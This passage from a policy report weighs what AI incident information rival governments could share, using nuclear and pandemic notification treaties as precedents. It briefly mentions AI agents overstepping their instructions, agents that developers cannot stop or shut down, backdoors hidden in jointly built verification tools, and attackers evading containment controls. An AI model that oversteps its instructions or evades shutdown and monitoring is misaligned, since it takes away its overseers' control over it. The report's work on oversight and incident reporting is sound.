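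Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples fit their theory only loosely. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth. The atomic bomb example has a similar weakness. Physicists published important results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the estimates converged, the United States became more secretive and less cautious. The theory predicts this, but the war was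 also making the rivals more hostile, which could also explain the change.

The results also depend on the assumption, made in both basic models, that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's carelessness add to the risk as well, states took fewer precautions, because each received less of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to current AI development, in which any frontier developer can have a serious incident while working toward a more powerful system.

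According to a summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and others, a larger gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind might therefore lead it to gamble instead of giving up.

Sharing evidence of the danger may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players fear coming second so much that they deploy early however large the shared catastrophe might be. A warning would then have to change something besides the players' estimate of the damage, such as the cost of precautions or the penalty for losing. *The IAEA Solution* considers one such change, a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement, but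 it requires leaders to hand over knowledge they usually guard.

Governments can't measure *m* or *e* with any confidence, and they would probably disagree about both. An incident channel should therefore carry only as much capability information as the recipient needs to act on a warning.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

A government may want to check what its rival tells it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. A state must reveal enough about its weapons for others to see that it is keeping its promise, but the same information may make the state easier to attack. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar Vaynman gave at Harvard, notes that monitoring can also reveal capabilities or targets that the agreement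 doesn't cover.

Suppose a country has 100 missile sites. Its rival will trust an agreement only after seeing at least 60 of them. The country fears that a rival who knew where more than 40 were could destroy its forces in a surprise attack. No inspection plan satisfies both, so they keep arming even though both would be better off if they stopped. If a better inspection method let the rival trust the agreement after seeing 30 sites, showing it any number from 30 to 40 would satisfy both. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends their model to the case where both sides may arm and finds that the main results still hold.

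AI inspections would face the same difficulty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors sent to certify a data centre's computing power could also learn about its security systems and the weaknesses of its hardware. One solution is to limit what inspectors can see. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Despite these technical limits, the United States and Russia both later left the treaty for political reasons.

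An agreement to give warnings requires much less transparency than an agreement to stop building something, because the country that sends a warning chooses what to put in it. But to check whether silence means that nothing has happened, the other country would need access to the developer's records, which may contain the most valuable information about capabilities. Rivals may therefore agree on a duty to warn but leave it largely unverified.

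Some Chinese scholars also recommend starting where secrecy matters least. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) expect mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to remain difficult in the near term. They suggest joint discussions of testing and better communication about major AI incidents, partly because each country may mistake the other's technical failures for hostile acts.

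### What the United States told its rivals about nuclear locks

States have sometimes helped rivals make dangerous technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues recount this example, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States had an interest in sharing the designs because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the locks would not make Soviet weapons more powerful.

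The Americans could explain early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, while withholding sensitive information about the weapons themselves, because the locks were simple. Later PALs were more complex and sat deeper inside the warhead, so it was hard to explain one without revealing something about the weapon's design. In the 1990s the United States refused a Chinese request for help with such locks. After 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites but did not share its lock designs.

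These decisions suggest that a state will share a safety measure with a rival if it can separate the measure from the weapon. They are weaker evidence that sharing worked, since the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep control of its weapons and might have developed similar locks anyway. The transfer also required no access to Soviet weapons, so the Soviet Union could use the idea without showing Americans how it did so.

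RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the PAL case that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, and that later cooperation may depend on whether experts from the two countries have already been talking. Some of these contacts have continued, at least on nuclear security. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the two countries, but their experts met again in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened ten years earlier.

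The analogy with AI is limited because AI developers often can't separate safety from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them better at following instructions and therefore more useful. A country that shared an improved version of the method could make its rival both safer and stronger.

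### Which AI research rivals could share

Bucknall and his co-authors identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance the most powerful AI systems worldwide, including their dangerous abilities.
- It could help the rival to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other national secrets. Two countries studying how AI might attack their power grids, for instance, would have to discuss the weak points of those grids.
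- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

They apply these criteria to four areas of research and judge verification and shared protocols less difficult than infrastructure and evaluation.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules on who should receive which details. They mostly record what all parties already know, so rivals can negotiate them without revealing anything new. Rivals can even write standards for protecting model weights together if each developer keeps its own security measures secret. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own products and could do the same with AI.

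Verification means checking a claim someone has made, such as that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power. This reveals less than an open-ended search for everything a model can do. But a partner could build a hidden flaw into a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall et al. suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

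Shared infrastructure is riskier. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. Software for running tests is less risky. The UK's AI Security Institute has published its testing framework, Inspect, which reveals nothing sensitive about national systems.

Sharing methods for evaluating models can be risky because the techniques testers use to find out the most a model can do can also improve it in ordinary use. Testers once found that models solved many problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. A test of whether a model can attack computer networks may reveal what the test's designers know about such attacks, and its scores would help a rival measure its own progress towards that ability. Tests for false or biased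 answers carry less risk. The safety of the exchange of testing practices that the United States and China are planning therefore depends on which tests it covers.

RAND is more cautious and considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation and focus on subjects such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting. It agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but is less encouraging about joint research on verification. But without that research, rivals would find it harder to move from promises to agreements they can check.

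The ranking of the four areas is a judgement about risks only, and the benefits are left for later work. A low-risk standard that nobody uses in an emergency may be worth less than a riskier exchange that stops a runaway agent. Each area also contains both harmless and dangerous items, so governments need to decide item by item. The table below lists six types of information separately. Its last column is a judgement based on the research above, because AI rivals have little experience of officially sharing any of these types.

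| Type of information | Benefit of sharing | Danger | Safest form of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident facts | The victim can limit the damage and has less reason to suspect an attack. Other developers can look for the same fault. | Details may show what a model can do or help someone to repeat the incident. | A prompt confidential notice with times, affected systems and traces to look for, but without training methods or full logs |
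| Containment methods | Precautions become cheaper for everyone, and the victim can stop an agent sooner. | Attackers may learn how to evade the controls. Some methods also make models more useful. | Published general procedures, with specific instructions for those dealing with an incident |
| Evaluation methods | Countries can understand each other's results and recognise the same dangers. | Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can improve it. Some tests reveal military or biological secrets. | Common test software and reporting standards, while each country keeps its most sensitive tests to itself |
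| Unpatched flaws | The owner can repair a system before anyone exploits it. | Anyone else who learns of the flaw can use it for an attack. | A private report to whoever can repair the flaw, and wider publication after the repair |
| Capability levels | A distant laggard may stop racing, and exaggerated fears may subside. | Close rivals may cut safety, and a bitter laggard may gamble. | Broad categories, and only when the recipient needs them to judge how serious a warning is |
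| Model internals, such as weights and training methods | Foreign experts could help to find the cause of a failure. | A rival could copy the model, catch up or find new ways to attack it. | No direct transfer; the developer or its own government examines the model and shares the safety findings |

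## Have states kept their promises to warn each other?

Since 1971, governments have signed several agreements to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. They have seldom broken these promises openly. More often they have warned late, sent too little information or relied on wording that let them stay silent.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons and to notify the other:

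- immediately, of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon
- immediately, if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference
- in advance, of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction

Except for planned launches, the agreement requires a warning only if an event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that for itself. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement does not provide for inspections or cover civilian reactors.

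Two false alarms showed how much the agreement left out. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the American warning system and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers soon recognised the mistake. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of it from press reports and complained to President Jimmy Carter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, and the public heard nothing about it until the 1990s. Arguably, neither near miss triggered the agreement, because the systems had detected no real missiles. Explaining the errors would also have revealed to a rival how each warning system could fail.

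### Chernobyl, day by day

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded shortly before 1:30 a.m. on 26 April 1986. No treaty in force obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours.

At first, Soviet leaders did not know how bad the Chernobyl accident was. The first official report to the Politburo, the committee that ran the country, claimed that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that the reactor core was cooling, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American documents. Health officials saw no need to evacuate anyone. A government commission flew to the plant later that day.

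On Sunday 27 April, better information reached Moscow, and Soviet leaders decided to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant. By then, radioactive air had crossed the Baltic. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that radiation began to rise that day at some of Sweden's permanent monitoring stations, though nobody yet recognised the cause.

On Monday 28 April, employees who had walked across open ground at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, set off radiation alarms at the gates. Kyiv Post places this just before 7 a.m. The plant's managers suspected their own reactors and sent home everyone they could spare. The radiation institute heard at about 10 a.m. and soon learned of similar readings elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland and Denmark. Shortly after noon, Sweden's defence research institute analysed an air filter from Stockholm, part of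 a network built to detect nuclear weapons tests. The mixture of radioactive substances could only have come from a reactor. The Swedes used wind data to trace the air back over the western Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. they had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

In Moscow, the Politburo was discussing what to announce. According to the working record in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a quick statement, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic, and suggested giving special information to friendly countries that had bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that they should inform the Soviet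 public first.

When Scandinavian governments asked, Soviet officials nevertheless denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. Moscow television broadcast a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m., more than 67 hours after the explosion. It mentioned a damaged reactor and help for those affected, but gave no radiation levels or forecast of where the cloud would go. A White House spokesman said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported. UPI also described the broadcast as the first time the Soviet Union had acknowledged a nuclear accident.

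After the Chernobyl accident, a Soviet crisis group approved messages to the leaders of several capitalist and socialist countries on 29 April 1986, according to its minutes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet public did not learn the real extent of the disaster until a news conference ten days after the accident.

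The delay had two causes. On Saturday the leaders were misinformed because bad news from the plant had not reached them. By Sunday evening they knew enough to evacuate a town but still told no other country. In terms of the model above, Dobrynin was arguing that *p*, the chance of exposure, was close to 1. Nobody in the working record mentions Sweden, so the expectation of discovery may have influenced the Politburo before the discovery itself did.

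The harm done by the silence depended on distance. The Swedish institute saw little need for protection from the cloud itself and never recommended iodine tablets. Its main measures concerned food, such as keeping cows indoors where the grass was contaminated. A warning on Saturday would have spared Forsmark an evacuation and let Sweden start measurements earlier, but it would probably have prevented only a small part of the radiation dose. An early warning mattered more for Poland, which gave iodine to more than ten million children from 29 April. Iodine protects the thyroid best when people take it before or just as radioactive iodine arrives, and the cloud had reached Poland by the early hours of 28 April.

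### The 1986 Convention on Early Notification

On 26 September 1986, five months after the accident, IAEA member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a companion treaty on assistance. The notification convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport of nuclear material and the use of radioactive substances in medicine, industry and spacecraft (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). It applies to both private and government operators.

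States must give warning of an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident may affect, giving its nature, time and place. It can contact those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the warning on to all its members. Each country must keep a contact point available at all hours.

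After the first notice, the state must promptly send whatever it knows about:

- the time, place and nature of the accident and the facility involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures outside the plant, taken or planned
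- how the release will probably behave over time

The notifying state must send updates as the emergency develops and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected countries. The required information is what a neighbour needs to decide whether to distribute iodine or keep cattle indoors, and it reveals little about how to build a reactor. The notifying state may also mark information as confidential.

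The convention still leaves a great deal to the government that has had the accident. It does not specify what radiation level has "safety significance" or how many hours "forthwith" allows. The state has to send only the data available to it, so if its monitoring is poor, its report will contain little. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said that they would. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, gives the IAEA no power to inspect a suspected site, and lets a state opt out of binding arbitration when it joins.

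On 3 October 1986 an explosion and fire crippled the K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, near Bermuda. Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan within about a day. The new convention was not yet in force, but the 1971 agreement was, and a burning missile submarine so close to the American coast could have alarmed the United States. American forces would have found the submarine anyway, so the Soviet Union revealed little by reporting the accident first.

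### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Japan gave its first notice promptly. Its officials were in contact with the IAEA within hours, and the government declared a nuclear emergency that evening. Japan could hardly have hidden the accident, since television viewers around the world watched a reactor building explode the next day.

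Japan did less well at sharing data afterwards. It rated the accident level 5 on the seven-level international scale on 18 March and raised it to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, only on 12 April. The plant's owner, TEPCO, did not confirm a meltdown until May, and a 2016 inquiry found that its president had told staff to avoid the word. On 14 March the government gave American forces its forecasts of where the radiation would spread, but it did not release them to the Japanese public until 23 March. When TEPCO began to release more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea in April, South Korea complained that it had not been told beforehand.

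Part of the problem was that the tsunami had disabled many of the plant's instruments, so the company could not tell what was happening inside the reactors. The convention excuses such gaps by requiring only data "as then available", but neighbours still have to act without knowing whether the state is withholding information or has none. The IAEA could not fill the gap at first because its role was mainly to pass on facts that Japan had confirmed. In September 2011 its members adopted an action plan that asked it also to analyse the available information and forecast how an emergency might develop.

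Reporting did not protect Japan from economic harm. Fifty-five countries and regions restricted imports of its food. Most of these restrictions would have followed anyway once the radiation became known, so they are better evidence of the economic harm from a nuclear accident than of any harm from reporting it.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In October 2017 most European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. Someone had released a large amount, but no country had sent a warning. The IAEA asked its members whether anything had happened on their territory, and none reported an event that would explain the release.

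The most detailed investigation is *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019). They collected more than 1,300 readings from 176 measuring stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. The readings were hard to compare because stations change their air filters at different intervals. If a filter runs for a week but the cloud passes in a day, the weekly average is only a seventh of the level on that day. The researchers therefore estimated how long the cloud had stayed over each station and corrected the readings.

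The cloud's composition helped narrow down its source. A reactor accident like Chernobyl releases dozens of radioactive substances, but this cloud contained almost only ruthenium. Masson and colleagues estimated that the material was about two years old and concluded that it had escaped at a late stage of reprocessing, the chemical separation of used nuclear fuel. They suggest that the release may have been linked to the production of a large cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment. The Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals had agreed to supply such a source to a laboratory in Italy.

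The study identified Mayak as the most likely origin, but neither Mayak nor any other Russian nuclear facility has reported an incident, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Inverse's *Radioactive cloud over Europe finally traced to source* reports that Russian officials denied Mayak was responsible and suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere. France's radiation institute had already noted that the IAEA knew of no satellite re-entry that could account for the ruthenium. Russia's weather service had recorded ruthenium near Mayak at almost a thousand times the previous month's level.

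It is less clear whether anyone broke the convention than whether there was an accident. Masson and colleagues put the release at about 250 terabecquerels, nearly 18 times as much ruthenium-106 as the American weapons plant at Hanford released between 1944 and 1972. But the levels in Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that the release had no "safety significance" for another state. The opposing argument is that the convention also covers releases that *may* prove significant, and nobody at the plant could have known that the cloud would be harmless by the time it crossed a border. The convention leaves this judgement to the state responsible for the plant, which has the most reason to decide that a release is not significant.

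European monitors detected the cloud within days, but detection alone put little pressure on the state responsible to admit it. Others also had to prove where the cloud came from, and the full scientific case took almost two years. In the model, *p* must therefore be the chance that others convincingly trace an incident to its source, not just the chance that they notice it.

### What the health regulations require

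The warning about SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, came late, as it had with Chernobyl. The first cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until 11 February 2003. The rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not cover a new disease.

WHO's members replaced those rules with the International Health Regulations (2005). They adopted them on 23 May 2005, and the regulations came into force on 15 June 2007, according to Bahrain's Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. Four diseases always require notification, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, Annex 2 of the regulations asks four questions:

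1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO. Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases always go through this test.

The fourth question turns a common reason for staying silent into a reason to report. Suppose a hospital has six patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia, and nobody knows yet how easily it spreads. The event is unusual, which gives one yes. The health ministry also fears that neighbours will close their borders, which gives a second yes, so it must report.

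A country must give notice of an event within 24 hours of assessing it. National authorities have 48 hours to assess urgent reports that reach them, so a warning can legally take three days from that point, plus the time the report took to reach them from the hospital. If local officials hold back a report, the 48 hours do not begin.

Unlike the IAEA under the nuclear convention, WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news articles or messages from doctors, and ask the country to verify them. The country must reply or acknowledge the request within 24 hours. WHO must offer to work with the country to assess the danger, but if the country refuses and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states. It cannot send inspectors without permission or punish a country that hides an outbreak.

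### The first weeks of COVID-19

COVID-19 tested these rules, and WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources before it received any formal notification. On 30 December 2019, the health authorities in Wuhan sent hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leaked online. The next day, WHO learned of the outbreak from a bulletin on the Wuhan health commission's website and from its own monitoring of public sources. It asked China for verification on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January with a report of 44 cases.

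Further information came more slowly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the sequence was not public until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. The authorities closed that team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Wuhan police had already reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

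In a statement quoted in The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026), WHO defends its part in these events, saying it asked China for information after the first reports and had alerted the world by 11 January, when China reported its first death.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, was more critical in 2021. Its leaders were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the unusual cases, but found the international procedure too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It thought WHO could probably have declared an international emergency after its expert committee's first meeting on 22 January, instead of on 30 January. It also faulted most governments for waiting to see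 what would happen in February, after the emergency had begun.

The panel's criticism of February shows that a warning system also depends on governments acting on the warnings. Every government had an official warning by 30 January, yet many did little for weeks. A second review, by a committee WHO convened to examine the regulations, found that countries still hesitate to report because they fear restrictions on travel and trade. An earlier notification from Wuhan would have helped countries that were prepared to use it. It is much harder to say how many lives it would have saved, because the governments that were slow to act might have wasted the extra days too.

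### The 2024 amendments and their status in 2026

WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments create a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for the most dangerous outbreaks, and add commitments to solidarity and fairness in access to medical supplies. They do not set penalties for late reporting.

Amendments bind every party that does not object in time. According to UK Parliament records, Britain had ten months from WHO's formal notice on 19 September 2024 to reject any of the amendments or enter a reservation. The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 for countries that accepted them.

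The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio argued that the amendments could interfere with the country's right to make its own health policy, Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports. They also complained that the text did too little about WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship, especially by China, during epidemics. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments were clear about national sovereignty and that WHO could not order lockdowns.

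The two American complaints call for conflicting remedies. To stop a government from suppressing news of an outbreak, WHO would have to demand more of its members, but respecting their sovereignty limits what it can demand. The amendments leave this conflict largely unresolved.

Italy also announced a rejection in July 2025. *Who Else Rejected the 2024 IHR Amendments?* (Nass, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner against the amendments, cites a WHO count of 11 rejections among 196 parties by September 2025. It adds New Zealand and Slovakia for March 2026, but it relies partly on a chatbot's answers, so it is weak evidence of which countries rejected the amendments.

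The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. It plans to work directly with other countries on disease surveillance, The Citizen reports. It could get information from close partners through separate agreements, but it would have to negotiate one with every country where an outbreak might begin. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave.

A new committee is to help the other parties carry out the regulations. It was due to hold its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026. In *WHO*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) quote the committee's draft mandate, which emphasises collaboration and learning from other members. They argue that the draft would weaken states' oversight of WHO's staff. Even if states kept that oversight strong, a forum for exchanging advice would put little pressure on a government determined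 to hide an outbreak.

The separate WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, is still incomplete because countries are negotiating an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and medicines developed from them. The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, is expected to consider the annex in May 2027, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*. The annex would link sharing information to a reward, and the research on meningitis reporting suggests this works better than an obligation alone.

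### Comparing the cases

The table measures the delay until the first official warning or public statement. Costs include harm that would have followed discovery even without a report.

| Case | Trigger in the rules | Independent detection | Delay | Cost to the reporter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American false alarm, 1979 | Unidentified objects on a warning system, if they could create a risk of war | Journalists found out | No known prompt warning | Embarrassment and doubts about the warning system | Brezhnev complained to Carter |
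| Chernobyl, 1986 | None in force | Sweden, after two days | 67 hours | European bans on food imports and loss of trust | States adopted the 1986 convention |
| K-219, 1986 | Weapons incident that could create a risk of war | Almost certain | About a day | Small | The accident caused no confrontation |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Cholera, plague and yellow fever only | Online rumours | About three months | Losses in travel and trade | States rewrote the health regulations |
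| Fukushima, 2011 | Release that could be significant for another state | Immediate | Hours | Import restrictions by 55 countries and regions | The IAEA gained an analytical role |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | Release that could be significant for another state | Stations in 29 countries, but no quick proof of the source | No warning | None, because no state reported | No state accepted responsibility |
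| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Two of the four Annex 2 questions | Open sources, within a day of the internal notices | Four days from those notices to China's reply | Travel bans and blame | The virus spread worldwide, and states amended the regulations |

Governments warned others fastest when they expected them to identify both the incident and its source very soon, as with Fukushima, the K-219 and South Africa's report of Omicron. They could stay silent most easily when outsiders could not prove the source, as with the ruthenium. The number of people the news had to pass through also seems to matter. Local officials held back or softened bad news in both Chernobyl and Wuhan, whereas the South African scientists published their own findings. The harm a country expected from reporting explains less, since Japan and South Africa both reported promptly and suffered heavy restrictions.

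The treaties' contribution is harder to judge. The fairest comparisons involve the same country before and after a new rule. China took about three months to report SARS under the old health regulations and days to answer WHO about COVID-19 under the new ones. But by 2019 China also had better laboratories and far more people online, so news would have spread sooner under any rules. The Soviet Union took almost three days to acknowledge Chernobyl and about one to report the accident on the submarine K-219. It had signed a convention between the two accidents, but its leaders had also just seen how much harm secrecy could do.

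Seven cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. Japan, for example, warned other countries quickly about the Fukushima accident, but it is a democracy with a free press, an American ally and a party to a notification treaty, and television cameras were filming the accident. Any of these could explain its speed.

The list also leaves out incidents that nobody discovered, which makes governments look more honest than they are. Suppose there are 20 incidents, and other countries would find out about ten of them even if nobody reported them. Suppose also that governments report nine of those ten, but only one of the ten they could hide. Historians would then know of 11 incidents and calculate that governments reported 91% of them, when the true rate is 50%. Such a count can miss accidents like the one at Mayak in September 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded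 and forced about 10,000 people from their homes. The Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

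## Which AI incidents should one government report to another?

Under the nuclear convention, the state that has had an accident decides whether the release has "safety significance" for its neighbours, and after the ruthenium cloud no state reported anything. An agreement on AI would need a clearer trigger, the condition that obliges a state to send a notification. If the trigger is too low, states send too many trivial reports and show rivals what their models can do, but if it is too high, the warning comes after the damage. The United States and China have not published a trigger for their new channel.

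Suppose that AI agents from one country overstep their instructions 2,000 times a year, and that ten of these incidents threaten another country. Reporting all 2,000 would mean five or six notices a day. Only one in 200 would matter, so the officials on duty would soon stop reading closely. Reporting only confirmed serious damage might produce three notices a year, all too late to prevent the damage.

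A government that cared about both countries' losses would send a notice when

*qH* > *K*.

Here *q* is the probability that the event threatens the recipient, *H* is the harm that a warning would let the recipient avoid, and *K* is the harm done by sending the warning, including by any secrets it gives away. Waiting for evidence improves the estimate of *q* but reduces *H*. Suppose that *K* is 1, *q* is 10%, and *H* is 50 today but only 4 in two weeks, when investigators will know whether the threat is real. Warning today is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 on average. Waiting avoids false alarms but is worth only 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3. The government should therefore warn at once, although nine out of ten such warnings will prove unnecessary. The threshold for warning should be lower for events that could end in catastrophe, where *H* is very large, than for routine malfunctions.

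### Four kinds of trigger

A harm trigger applies once damage reaches a certain level. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites EU rules for the financial sector, which classify a computer failure partly by whether it affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours. Outsiders can check afterwards whether an incident passed such limits. But AI developers often can't see the damage. A company whose model weights are stolen may know about the theft at once but never learn what the thief did with them.

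An event trigger applies as soon as a listed dangerous event happens, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The health regulations treat smallpox this way. For AI, the list might include the theft of a dangerous model's weights or an agent that its developer cannot stop. An event trigger gives the earliest warning of a real danger, but only if negotiators thought to list it.

A near-miss trigger requires a report even when no serious harm followed. Aviation authorities have long collected such reports under rules that keep learning from incidents separate from assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI law that requires near-miss reports in their own right. These reports mainly help other developers find the same fault, so a delay of some weeks often does little harm. Governments could therefore exchange them in periodic summaries instead of through an emergency channel.

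A pattern trigger adds up small events with a common cause. Under the EU's financial rules, companies must assess related failures over six months together. Someone would have to see reports from several AI developers to notice such a pattern, and two rival governments would each see only part of it unless they shared their reports.

### Eight steps from incident to decision

Gomez and colleagues combine all four kinds in a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They took 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and reduced them to eight. An assessor works through these in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means starting an international response, "alert" means passing on information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

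1. Was AI a cause? If the evidence is weak, the assessor keeps the case open while others investigate.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military AI, but the framework excludes nothing.
3. Does the incident need immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed their containment, or if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system.
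4. Is it part of a pattern? The assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause, 60 days for similar uses or users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. If there is a match, the assessor adds up the harm.
5. How bad is the harm? It must belong to one of ten categories, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy. The assessor then rates it on a five-level scale and escalates at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic).
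6. Does it cross borders? Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action in another country. Other cases of cross-border spread lead to an alert.
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others, even though the incident itself has stopped spreading? If so, the assessor escalates.
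8. Was it a near miss? The assessor sends an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same fault could affect other developers or countries.

For step 7, Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. They estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technical system and restoring society to its earlier state. A company might switch off a corrupted model within hours but need months to retrain it, and public trust could take years to recover. Nobody knows these values on the first day, so the initial decision uses the highest plausible *D*, because officials can downgrade an incident later but can't recover time lost by underestimating it.

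The framework leaves out intent, because assessors can rarely establish it early and it does not determine whether other countries need to act. Leaving it out makes sense when deciding whether to send a notice, but a notice to a rival still has to address intent.

### What happened when the designers tested it

Gomez and her co-authors applied the framework to ten real incidents. Five led to escalation:

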